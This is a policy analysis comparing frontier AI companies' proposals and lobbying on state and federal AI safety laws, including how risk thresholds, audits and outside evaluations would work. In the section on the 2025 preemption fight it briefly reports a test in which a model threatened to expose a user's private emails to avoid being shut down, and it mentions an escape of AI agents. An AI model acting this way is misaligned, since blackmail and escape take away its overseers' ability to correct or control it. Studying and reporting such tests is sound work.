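A legislature that wanted to enact a limit on AI risk would have to answer six questions. The table below compares four sets of documents on those questions: the Frontier Model Forum's two papers from 2025, OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework from June 2026, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. The entries for the bill are based on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

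| Question | FMF papers | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a risk is acceptable? | Unnamed "governance structures", after public discussion | The developer, after hearing CAISI's advice | The developer and an independent evaluator; an agency acts on their findings | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
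| Which harms count? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; dangerous autonomous behaviour | The same weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; misalignment; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model escaping its developer's control |
| How large a harm? | "Severe harm to many people", or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | Recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53 (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion) | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
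| How probable? | No figure | No figure | No figure; "material" and "significant" | No figure; "foreseeable" and "imminent" |
| On what evidence? | Threat models, capability tests and expert judgement | The developer's tests, a CAISI evaluation and outside audits | The developer's risk reports and an independent evaluator's review | The Commerce Department's own case to the court |
| With what consequence? | None proposed | Published findings and advice; the developer may still release the model | Fines, a halt to new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models in use | A court order blocking the model's release or use |

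Anthropic answers five of the six questions in both of its texts. OpenAI answers four, but its answer to the last question is that the developer may go ahead anyway. Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body is about as specific as OpenAI's, since it also gives no size or probability of harm. The FMF's papers are the least specific, partly because the FMF was surveying company practice rather than drafting a law.

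Governments can state the size of a harm without new science, and they already do. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report cited Britain's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would count under Anthropic's draft bill but not under the British definition. People can debate which figure is better because both are public, but OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe", so it provides no figure to debate.

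All the companies use adjectives and adverbs to describe probability. The FMF's report collects several examples from its members' safety frameworks as of mid-2025. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" it. A company could apply any of these phrases to a remaining risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues looked at risk thresholds in several other industries and found that regulators very rarely state them in words alone.

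The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill is mainly about when a harm will happen. A model that criminals might use for an attack in the next ten years could be very dangerous without being an imminent danger. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, so each judge would have to work out how likely and how soon a disaster must be to count as imminent. The rulings might produce a consistent limit, but only after several disputed models had gone to court.

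The state laws that the companies borrowed from draw heavily on the companies' own practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding bills had failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. If legislators copy the companies' practice and the companies then cite the resulting laws, neither has to specify a numerical threshold.

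### What a harm minimum leaves open

The figure of 50 deaths is a harm minimum, which separates catastrophes from smaller harms without limiting the risk of either. For example, a hypothetical model A might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, while a hypothetical model B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing one that kills a million. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year, or long-run average, which is 0.06 for model A and 10 for model B.

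Both incidents would kill more than 50 people, so the minimum doesn't help a regulator decide which model to stop, if either. If the legislature also banned any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, model A would be illegal and model B would be legal. If it instead capped expected deaths at one per year, the reverse would be true.

Choosing the form of the limit is therefore a value judgement, even before a number is chosen. The probability cap treats a disaster that kills a million people the same as one that kills 60, while the cap on expected deaths treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths the same as ten certain deaths. Some people would think the cap on expected deaths too lenient, because a society can recover from ten deaths a year but perhaps not from losing a million people at once. The Dutch rule for industrial accidents reflects this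 view, because the probability it permits falls with the square of the number of deaths. It would ban both models, since model A's risk would be 3,600 times the limit and model B's ten billion times.

A harm minimum can also exclude a model that does more damage on average than either of these. If a third model were certain to cause one incident a year that killed 40 people and injured nobody else, its expected deaths would be four times model B's. But no single incident would kill more than 50 people, so its death toll would not make the risk catastrophic under a law like California's. Other laws might cover such a model, and legislators may have good reasons to reserve special rules for extreme events, but doing so is also a choice about which deaths those rules should prevent.

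Koessler and colleagues observe that the type of limit often reflects an unstated ethical view. They think numerical risk thresholds are based mostly on maximising overall welfare, but regulators can build in other principles. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could similarly set a lower limit for risks to especially vulnerable people, even if this saved fewer lives in total.

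Even researchers who want explicit limits have not agreed on one form. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to state the limit as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time, as the cap on expected deaths does. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest capping the probability of a described scenario, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. With the figures used above, models A and B would each pass one of these caps and fail the other. A legislature could avoid choosing by adopting both caps, but that would ban both models, and it would have to justify giving up their benefits.

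### Whether anyone could use a number yet

Leaving out the probability may honestly reflect how uncertain risk estimates are. Anthropic wrote in its framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline, and that it was more confident in some of its proposals than others. If a developer's experts put a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a legal cap of 1 in 10,000 would not settle whether the model complied, because the developer could cite the low estimate and a critic could cite the high one. The cap might also make the estimates seem more scientific than they are.

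Campos and colleagues would first set a risk tolerance, which they define as the total risk that society is willing to accept. They think regulators should in principle establish it through "democratically legitimate processes". A government can make that decision even when it is uncertain about a particular model.

Like Koessler and colleagues, they would then derive a capability threshold from the limit. They add a second threshold for how strong a model's safeguards must be at that level of capability. Any two of the limit, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards determine the third.

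As a simplified example, suppose the government accepts a 1% yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. If a model without safeguards would create a 10% chance, its safeguards have to prevent nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the next model would create a 20% chance, its safeguards have to prevent 19 in 20. A developer that could not do this would have to pause development until it could.

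The method still involves guesswork. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points, and the experts could be badly wrong. But other specialists could challenge a stated estimate, which they can hardly do with a company's view that its safeguards are "appropriate" unless they know how much risk the company meant to allow.

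A government can also decide in advance how to treat wide ranges of risk estimates. It might require the developer to show that even the highest credible estimate is below the cap, which would make the model with a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 illegal. Or it might use the middle of the range and accept more risk for the sake of the benefits. This choice is also a value judgement, so whoever sets the limit should make it.

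A government can settle only so much first. To choose a sensible tolerance, it needs rough estimates of the value of AI's benefits and the cost of reducing the risk, and those are uncertain too. A tolerance chosen now would have to be provisional, which is why Koessler and colleagues would let it inform decisions but not dictate them. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

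The companies could still have proposed a provisional figure. The Frontier Model Forum itself warned in February 2025 that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc". Uncertainty about probability also doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't specify the size of harm, or why none of the companies said whether a limit should apply to the probability of a disaster or to the expected number of deaths.

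### What experts wanted in 2024

The largest body of expert opinion on these questions comes from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, published in August 2025. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of the 166 who took part, only 116 finished. These are the average scores, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), for statements about which thresholds should exist and who should set them:

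| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be red lines, meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should both set them, for example with governments fixing the outer bounds | −0.03 |
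| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The respondents supported risk thresholds almost as strongly as capability thresholds, which in this survey also depended on whether safeguards were adequate. They wanted different risk thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22) and opposed a single threshold for all unacceptable risks (−0.67). A law based on their answers might set separate caps on the probability of mass deaths and of huge economic losses.

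The respondents' favourite way of choosing the limits was a panel of many groups. This resembles the "multilateral discussion" that the FMF called for, and like that proposal, it doesn't specify who would appoint the members or what would happen if they disagreed. On average, the respondents were neutral about letting governments fix the outer bounds while companies set individual thresholds, although this would be one way to combine a public limit on risk with the companies' knowledge of their models.

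The survey partly supports both sides of the argument about measurement. Respondents agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). They were somewhat more worried that companies might downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54). One participant in a public consultation alongside the survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

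Despite the unreliable estimates, the experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), and that a company should examine a model further before release if it exceeds one (1.49). The average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release. A government could follow this advice today by publishing a provisional threshold and requiring closer scrutiny of any model whose estimated risk might exceed it.

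Respondents were much less sure how to choose the number. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received similar, moderate support. Respondents were neutral about basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, even as a range.

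These averages warrant some caution. Schuett had already co-written the paper with Koessler that recommended risk thresholds, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it included no direct question about whether they are. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a country were in the United States or Britain. The survey also predates Claude Mythos Preview and the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, which may have changed some minds about how urgently governments need to set limits.

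Respondents also strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues used to mean frequently updated. This matters most if today's estimates are too poor to support a number, since a law could leave the number out and let an agency add one later. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework would both allow this. According to Hashim, however, Anthropic's draft bill would never let the Commerce Department set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could add a number. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language and "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

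## The companies' lobbying on state bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the companies have had to support or oppose actual limits mostly in state legislatures. Only California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model because its risk was too high, and neither became law in that form. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it and then gave it guarded approval. Later disputes have been about disclosure, audits, outside evaluation and liability.

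### SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
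- the same amount of harm from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so its harm minimum was exact for money but not for deaths.

Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk.

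Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, where courts weigh a danger against the cost of reducing it. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent $50 million in expected damage, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If the safeguard reduced the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $5 million, and the developer could reasonably omit it.

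Judges seldom calculate this literally, but under SB 1047 they would have had to decide whether a model's remaining risk was reasonable, and therefore how much risk was acceptable. The legislature would have set the standard in words, and the courts would have worked out what it meant case by case.

The early versions also created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer before its model had hurt anyone. In its first letter on the bill, in July 2024, Anthropic offered its support if legislators made several changes, including removing both provisions. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, so an inexperienced agency might order measures that did little for safety. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, with courts considering the quality of a company's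 safety protocol when deciding liability. Companies would then have a financial reason to find out which safeguards work.

This is a good argument against letting a new agency prescribe technical measures. It is weaker against early enforcement of a reasonable-care standard, because that standard lets the developer choose the safeguards. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

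Legislators accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. In August they removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and allowed penalties before any harm had occurred only for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop. In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill was substantially better and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and still had some concerns.

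OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious AI risks because they concern national security. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision of the bill. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished working at OpenAI, publicly disagreed with the company. His *In Support of SB 1047* described the bill as "extensively revised" after consultation with nearly every faction of the AI community.

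Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate an agency to license powerful models. SB 1047 was milder, because it would not have required developers to get permission to release a model. OpenAI could want a strict federal law and oppose a state one without contradicting itself, but its 2026 blueprint for a federal law also lacks a power to stop a release. A preference for federal action therefore explains only part of its opposition to SB 1047.

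Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Anthropic has since moved towards the version of the bill that it asked California to change. Its June 2026 framework would let a federal agency halt releases before any catastrophe. Amodei's explanation is that the company did not yet understand the risks well enough in 2024, which is consistent with its first letter. Even so, Anthropic wanted a federal agency to have powers in 2026 that it had helped to remove from a state bill two years earlier.

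### SB 53 and disclosure

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. SB 53 is a disclosure law that lets developers, rather than the state, set the thresholds for acceptable risk.

Earlier drafts were stricter. A legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes that legislators made to "address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

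- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- let developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

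The analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns, which is fairly direct evidence that lobbying weakened the bill. It does not identify which company, if any, asked for each change. The opponents it names are business groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, and three others, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless legislators amended it. Google is a member of the CCIA, but a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

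Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the date of the amended text. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was a harsher judgement of SB 1047 than Amodei had given Newsom.

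Anthropic acknowledged that the bill it endorsed would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. It argued that without a legal duty, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards and to let regulators update the rules. Legislators had just removed a limited power of that kind. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major lab to endorse the bill in 2025.

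In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53, OpenAI (2025) instead recommended that California avoid duplicating the requirements of "similar democratic regimes". It wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to evaluations with CAISI, so the proposal would have added little or nothing to its duties.

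Accepting the Code instead of SB 53 would not necessarily have lowered safety standards. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. But an agreement with CAISI is voluntary and does not have to require developers to publish a safety framework. California would have had to rely on officials in Brussels or Washington to enforce rules it could not change.

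Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law lets California's emergency services office designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, which meets a small part of OpenAI's request. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was publicly supporting SB 53 as part of an effort to raise the industry's "safety and security bar". One expert told the magazine that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from hindering competitors. OpenAI was already bound by the law by then, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity.

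### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act came closer than SB 53 to letting a state judge risk. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. As with SB 1047, a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

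Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with disclosure duties like those in SB 53, removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

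The initial bill also required outside audits. CSIS found that this requirement "faced fierce opposition" and was not in the signed text. California had removed its own audit requirement a few months earlier.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI endorsed the version with the deployment ban. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had not taken an official position, but he thought the bill was too broad and might harm smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law when Hochul signed it and repeated that they wanted a federal standard. In his July 2026 post on reverse federalism, Lehane credited New York with showing that other states could adopt California's approach. New York could serve as that example only because the amendments had brought its law so close to California's.

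### A liability shield in Illinois

In early 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill sponsored by Senator Bill Cunningham that would have reduced developers' existing legal exposure. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, protects a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them "intentionally or recklessly" and if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before releasing the model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or sign a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom to recognise the same two alternatives.

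Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In the earlier example, the developer that omitted a $20 million safeguard would be negligent but perhaps not reckless. Under SB 3444, victims of the resulting disaster probably could not recover damages from the developer if it had published its documents and followed its own protocol.

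The shield applied only to critical harms, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 99 people, injured nobody else and did little property damage, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence, but they could not if the weapon killed 100.

The state would have had no power to judge whether a developer's risk was acceptable, and would even have given up its courts' ability to judge, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had taken enough care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

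Anthropic announced its opposition to the bill in April, as Wired first reported. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That phrase slightly overstates the bill's protection for companies, which would still have been liable for smaller harms and for intentional or reckless conduct. But Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 letter, which had relied on liability as companies' main incentive to be careful. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

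OpenAI partly reversed itself in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor", according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, but had been "silent" on the safe harbour and had not meant to endorse it.

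The structure of SB 3444 makes this explanation hard to accept. The bill required a developer to publish a safety protocol and transparency report only "in order to satisfy the requirements" for the safe harbour, and a developer that published nothing merely lost that protection. Without the safe harbour, little of the bill would have remained to support. OpenAI did, however, carry its reversal into its next proposal, a June blueprint for a federal law that opposed "blanket safe harbors".

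SB 3444 did not advance. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### Illinois's audit law

Around the time it disavowed the shield, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a stronger Illinois bill. Anthropic had already supported an earlier version, SB 3261, which also covered child safety. Like the laws in California and New York, SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It adds an annual audit by an outside organisation.

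The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its framework and met the law's disclosure duties, not whether the framework permits too much risk. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if its experts estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at below 1 in 100. If they estimate 1 in 200 and the company follows all its other procedures, it should pass the audit, even if most people in Illinois would consider that risk far too high.

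The audit is still useful, because without one the public must mostly take a company's word that it has followed its own policy. California and New York had both dropped the audit requirement, and Illinois enacted it less than a year later. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously despite opposition from technology trade groups, including one backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The newsletter took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements as a sign that neither company expected compliance to be burdensome.

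Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### Independent evaluation in Massachusetts

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate added a requirement for outside evaluations to an economic development bill. Evaluators would assess a developer's models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days and publish their findings. Ryan (2026) noted in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Massachusetts would be the first US state with such a requirement, but that it could not use the findings to halt AI development.

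*Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment Senator Rush offered in the Massachusetts Legislature, would require each large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, estimating the risk that remained after safeguards. An evaluator independent of the developer would receive the unredacted report and access to the most capable models. The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk itself and state whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. A separate annual audit would check compliance, as in Illinois.

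The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, explore licensing evaluators and could rate the rigour of their work. Massachusetts would help decide who was competent to judge the risk, but not how much risk was acceptable. A developer could keep a model on the market even if an evaluator found a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a catastrophe. The finding might still influence customers and investors, and victims of a later disaster could cite it as evidence that the developer had been warned.

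Much of the amendment closely resembles the framework Anthropic had published six weeks earlier, including the ratings for evaluators and the pooled funding to pay them. The main difference is that Anthropic's framework would let a government agency act on an adverse finding.

Ryan reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Supporting it is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing SB 53, because the evaluations it would require go beyond what any state now requires of Anthropic. But the proposal resembles Anthropic's own, which also fits the theory that the company wants to write the rules.

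OpenAI and Google opposed the provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information. In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI suggested a requirement like Illinois's annual audit and warned against "fragmented oversight". Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

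The comparison is fair about the amount of work, but it overstates how thorough the Illinois audit is. A car inspector applies the state's safety standards, while an Illinois auditor mostly applies the developer's own.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. Rush's amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, though evaluations would take up the time of technical staff, which could delay a release indirectly. A more obvious weakness is that the public might learn of a danger too late. A company could release a model the day after an evaluation ended, and almost four months might pass before the next evaluation. The evaluator would then have up to 30 days after delivering its report to publish a version of it.

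OpenAI's federal blueprint includes periodic outside assessments. In Massachusetts, the company objects mainly to a state requiring such assessments and to how often they would take place.

Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill was still in a conference committee in early December. The House had passed its own version without the AI provisions, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree on a text before the session ends and the bill lapses. If they keep the provisions, Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, will also have to accept them.

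### The pattern by company

The table compares the companies' positions on four kinds of state rule. It leaves out the Frontier Model Forum, which has a policy against lobbying.

| Company | Disclosure | Outside audits and evaluations | Liability | State power to judge risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 before it passed; backed the New York and Illinois laws | Backed audits in Illinois and evaluations in Massachusetts | Preferred it to early enforcement in 2024; opposed the SB 3444 shield | Sought to limit it in SB 1047, then gave the amended bill guarded approval |
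| OpenAI | Sought an alternative to California's rules in 2025; later backed all three state laws | Backed audits in Illinois; opposed evaluations in Massachusetts | Backed SB 3444, then disavowed its shield | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Google | Did not endorse SB 53 before it passed | Opposed evaluations in Massachusetts | Opposed SB 1047, which would have strengthened it | Opposed SB 1047 |

Terms.Law describes Anthropic's approach as a ratchet, in which each state requires a little more of developers than the last. This description fits Anthropic's record on disclosure and evaluation, but not its record on giving governments the power to judge risk. Anthropic gave only guarded approval to SB 1047 and did not endorse the version of the RAISE Act with a deployment ban. It now wants a government agency to be able to block models, but has not yet fully supported a state bill that would grant this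 power.

OpenAI has tended to accept the strictest law in force, or about to be, and to oppose going further. In 2025 it sought an alternative to California's disclosure rules, though it now supports the rules. In 2026 it endorsed Illinois's audits and then recommended them to Massachusetts in place of evaluations. Google has only two known positions, both against the stricter option.

### Fifty sets of rules

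The companies say they lobby on state bills because fifty different state regimes would be unworkable. In a post introducing its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had faced different rules in every state. At the Illinois hearing in April 2026, TechNet's Jarrett Catlin warned that smaller companies would struggle to keep up and that some might leave a state whose rules were unusual. Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but it supports stronger state laws until there is one.

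The severity of the problem depends on how the laws differ. California usually allows 15 days to report a safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours. Separate evaluations could be much more expensive. If all fifty states required one every 120 days, a developer would need about 150 a year, and most would repeat the same tests.

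States could avoid this by accepting one another's evaluations. Under SB 3444, for example, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also comply with Illinois's. Such a rule has to define "similar" strictly, or companies will choose the state with the weakest requirements.

Uniformity also doesn't determine how strict the rules should be, since developers would face a single standard whether every state copied Massachusetts or Illinois. Lehane gives a separate argument for OpenAI's choice of Illinois, writing that federal experts are better placed than states to conduct highly technical reviews, partly because they have access to classified systems. That is a strong reason not to have state employees test whether models can help make weapons. It is a weaker objection to the Massachusetts bill, which would give the work to independent specialists,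 although they might also lack the classified information needed to judge some of the risks.

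## The companies' lobbying on federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but two proposals would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would give that power to the Commerce Department. A draft that Anthropic showed to congressional offices in the autumn would give it to a federal court, under a stricter test. OpenAI has backed parts of the House bill. Earlier federal lobbying was mostly about whether states could regulate AI at all.

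### The 2025 attempts to bar state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in their submissions to the White House, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google wanted federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier development. Neither company asked the federal government to set a limit on risk in place of the states.

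In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) writes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

The companies took different positions on the ban. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. When a senator asked Sam Altman about a ten-year pause, he said he wasn't sure what it would mean, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded good. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay on June 5 and asked for transparency rules. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private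 emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. He compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials, which reveal an aircraft's defects before it carries passengers.

Amodei's position is the hardest of the three to explain by self-interest, because the ban would have freed Anthropic from state rules too.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Republican leaders tried and failed that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so preemption still depended mainly on Congress.

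In May 2026, Transformer argued that the opponents of regulation had made a mistake by holding out, since every new state law improved safety advocates' negotiating position in Washington. Later events support this. By June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 ban, was offering federal disclosure rules and licensed auditors in exchange for a three-year ban.

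### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Bullock reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan joined him because of Claude Mythos Preview's cyberattack capabilities.

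The draft ran to 269 pages and even covered teacher training. Its main provisions on catastrophic risk concerned CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and made it something close to a regulator. CAISI would have administered disclosure rules, some of them copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. It would also have licensed "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that regularly assess whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate. These assessments go further than the audits in Illinois, which mainly check whether a company follows its own framework.

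Bullock thinks the power to make detailed rules is the main advantage of a federal law. In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the law requires only "generally accepted" standards and "demonstrated competence". He expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI could set minimum requirements for assessments and revoke the licence of an auditor that did poor work. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California has no realistic way to do that, and Bullock cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a "barebones" framework.

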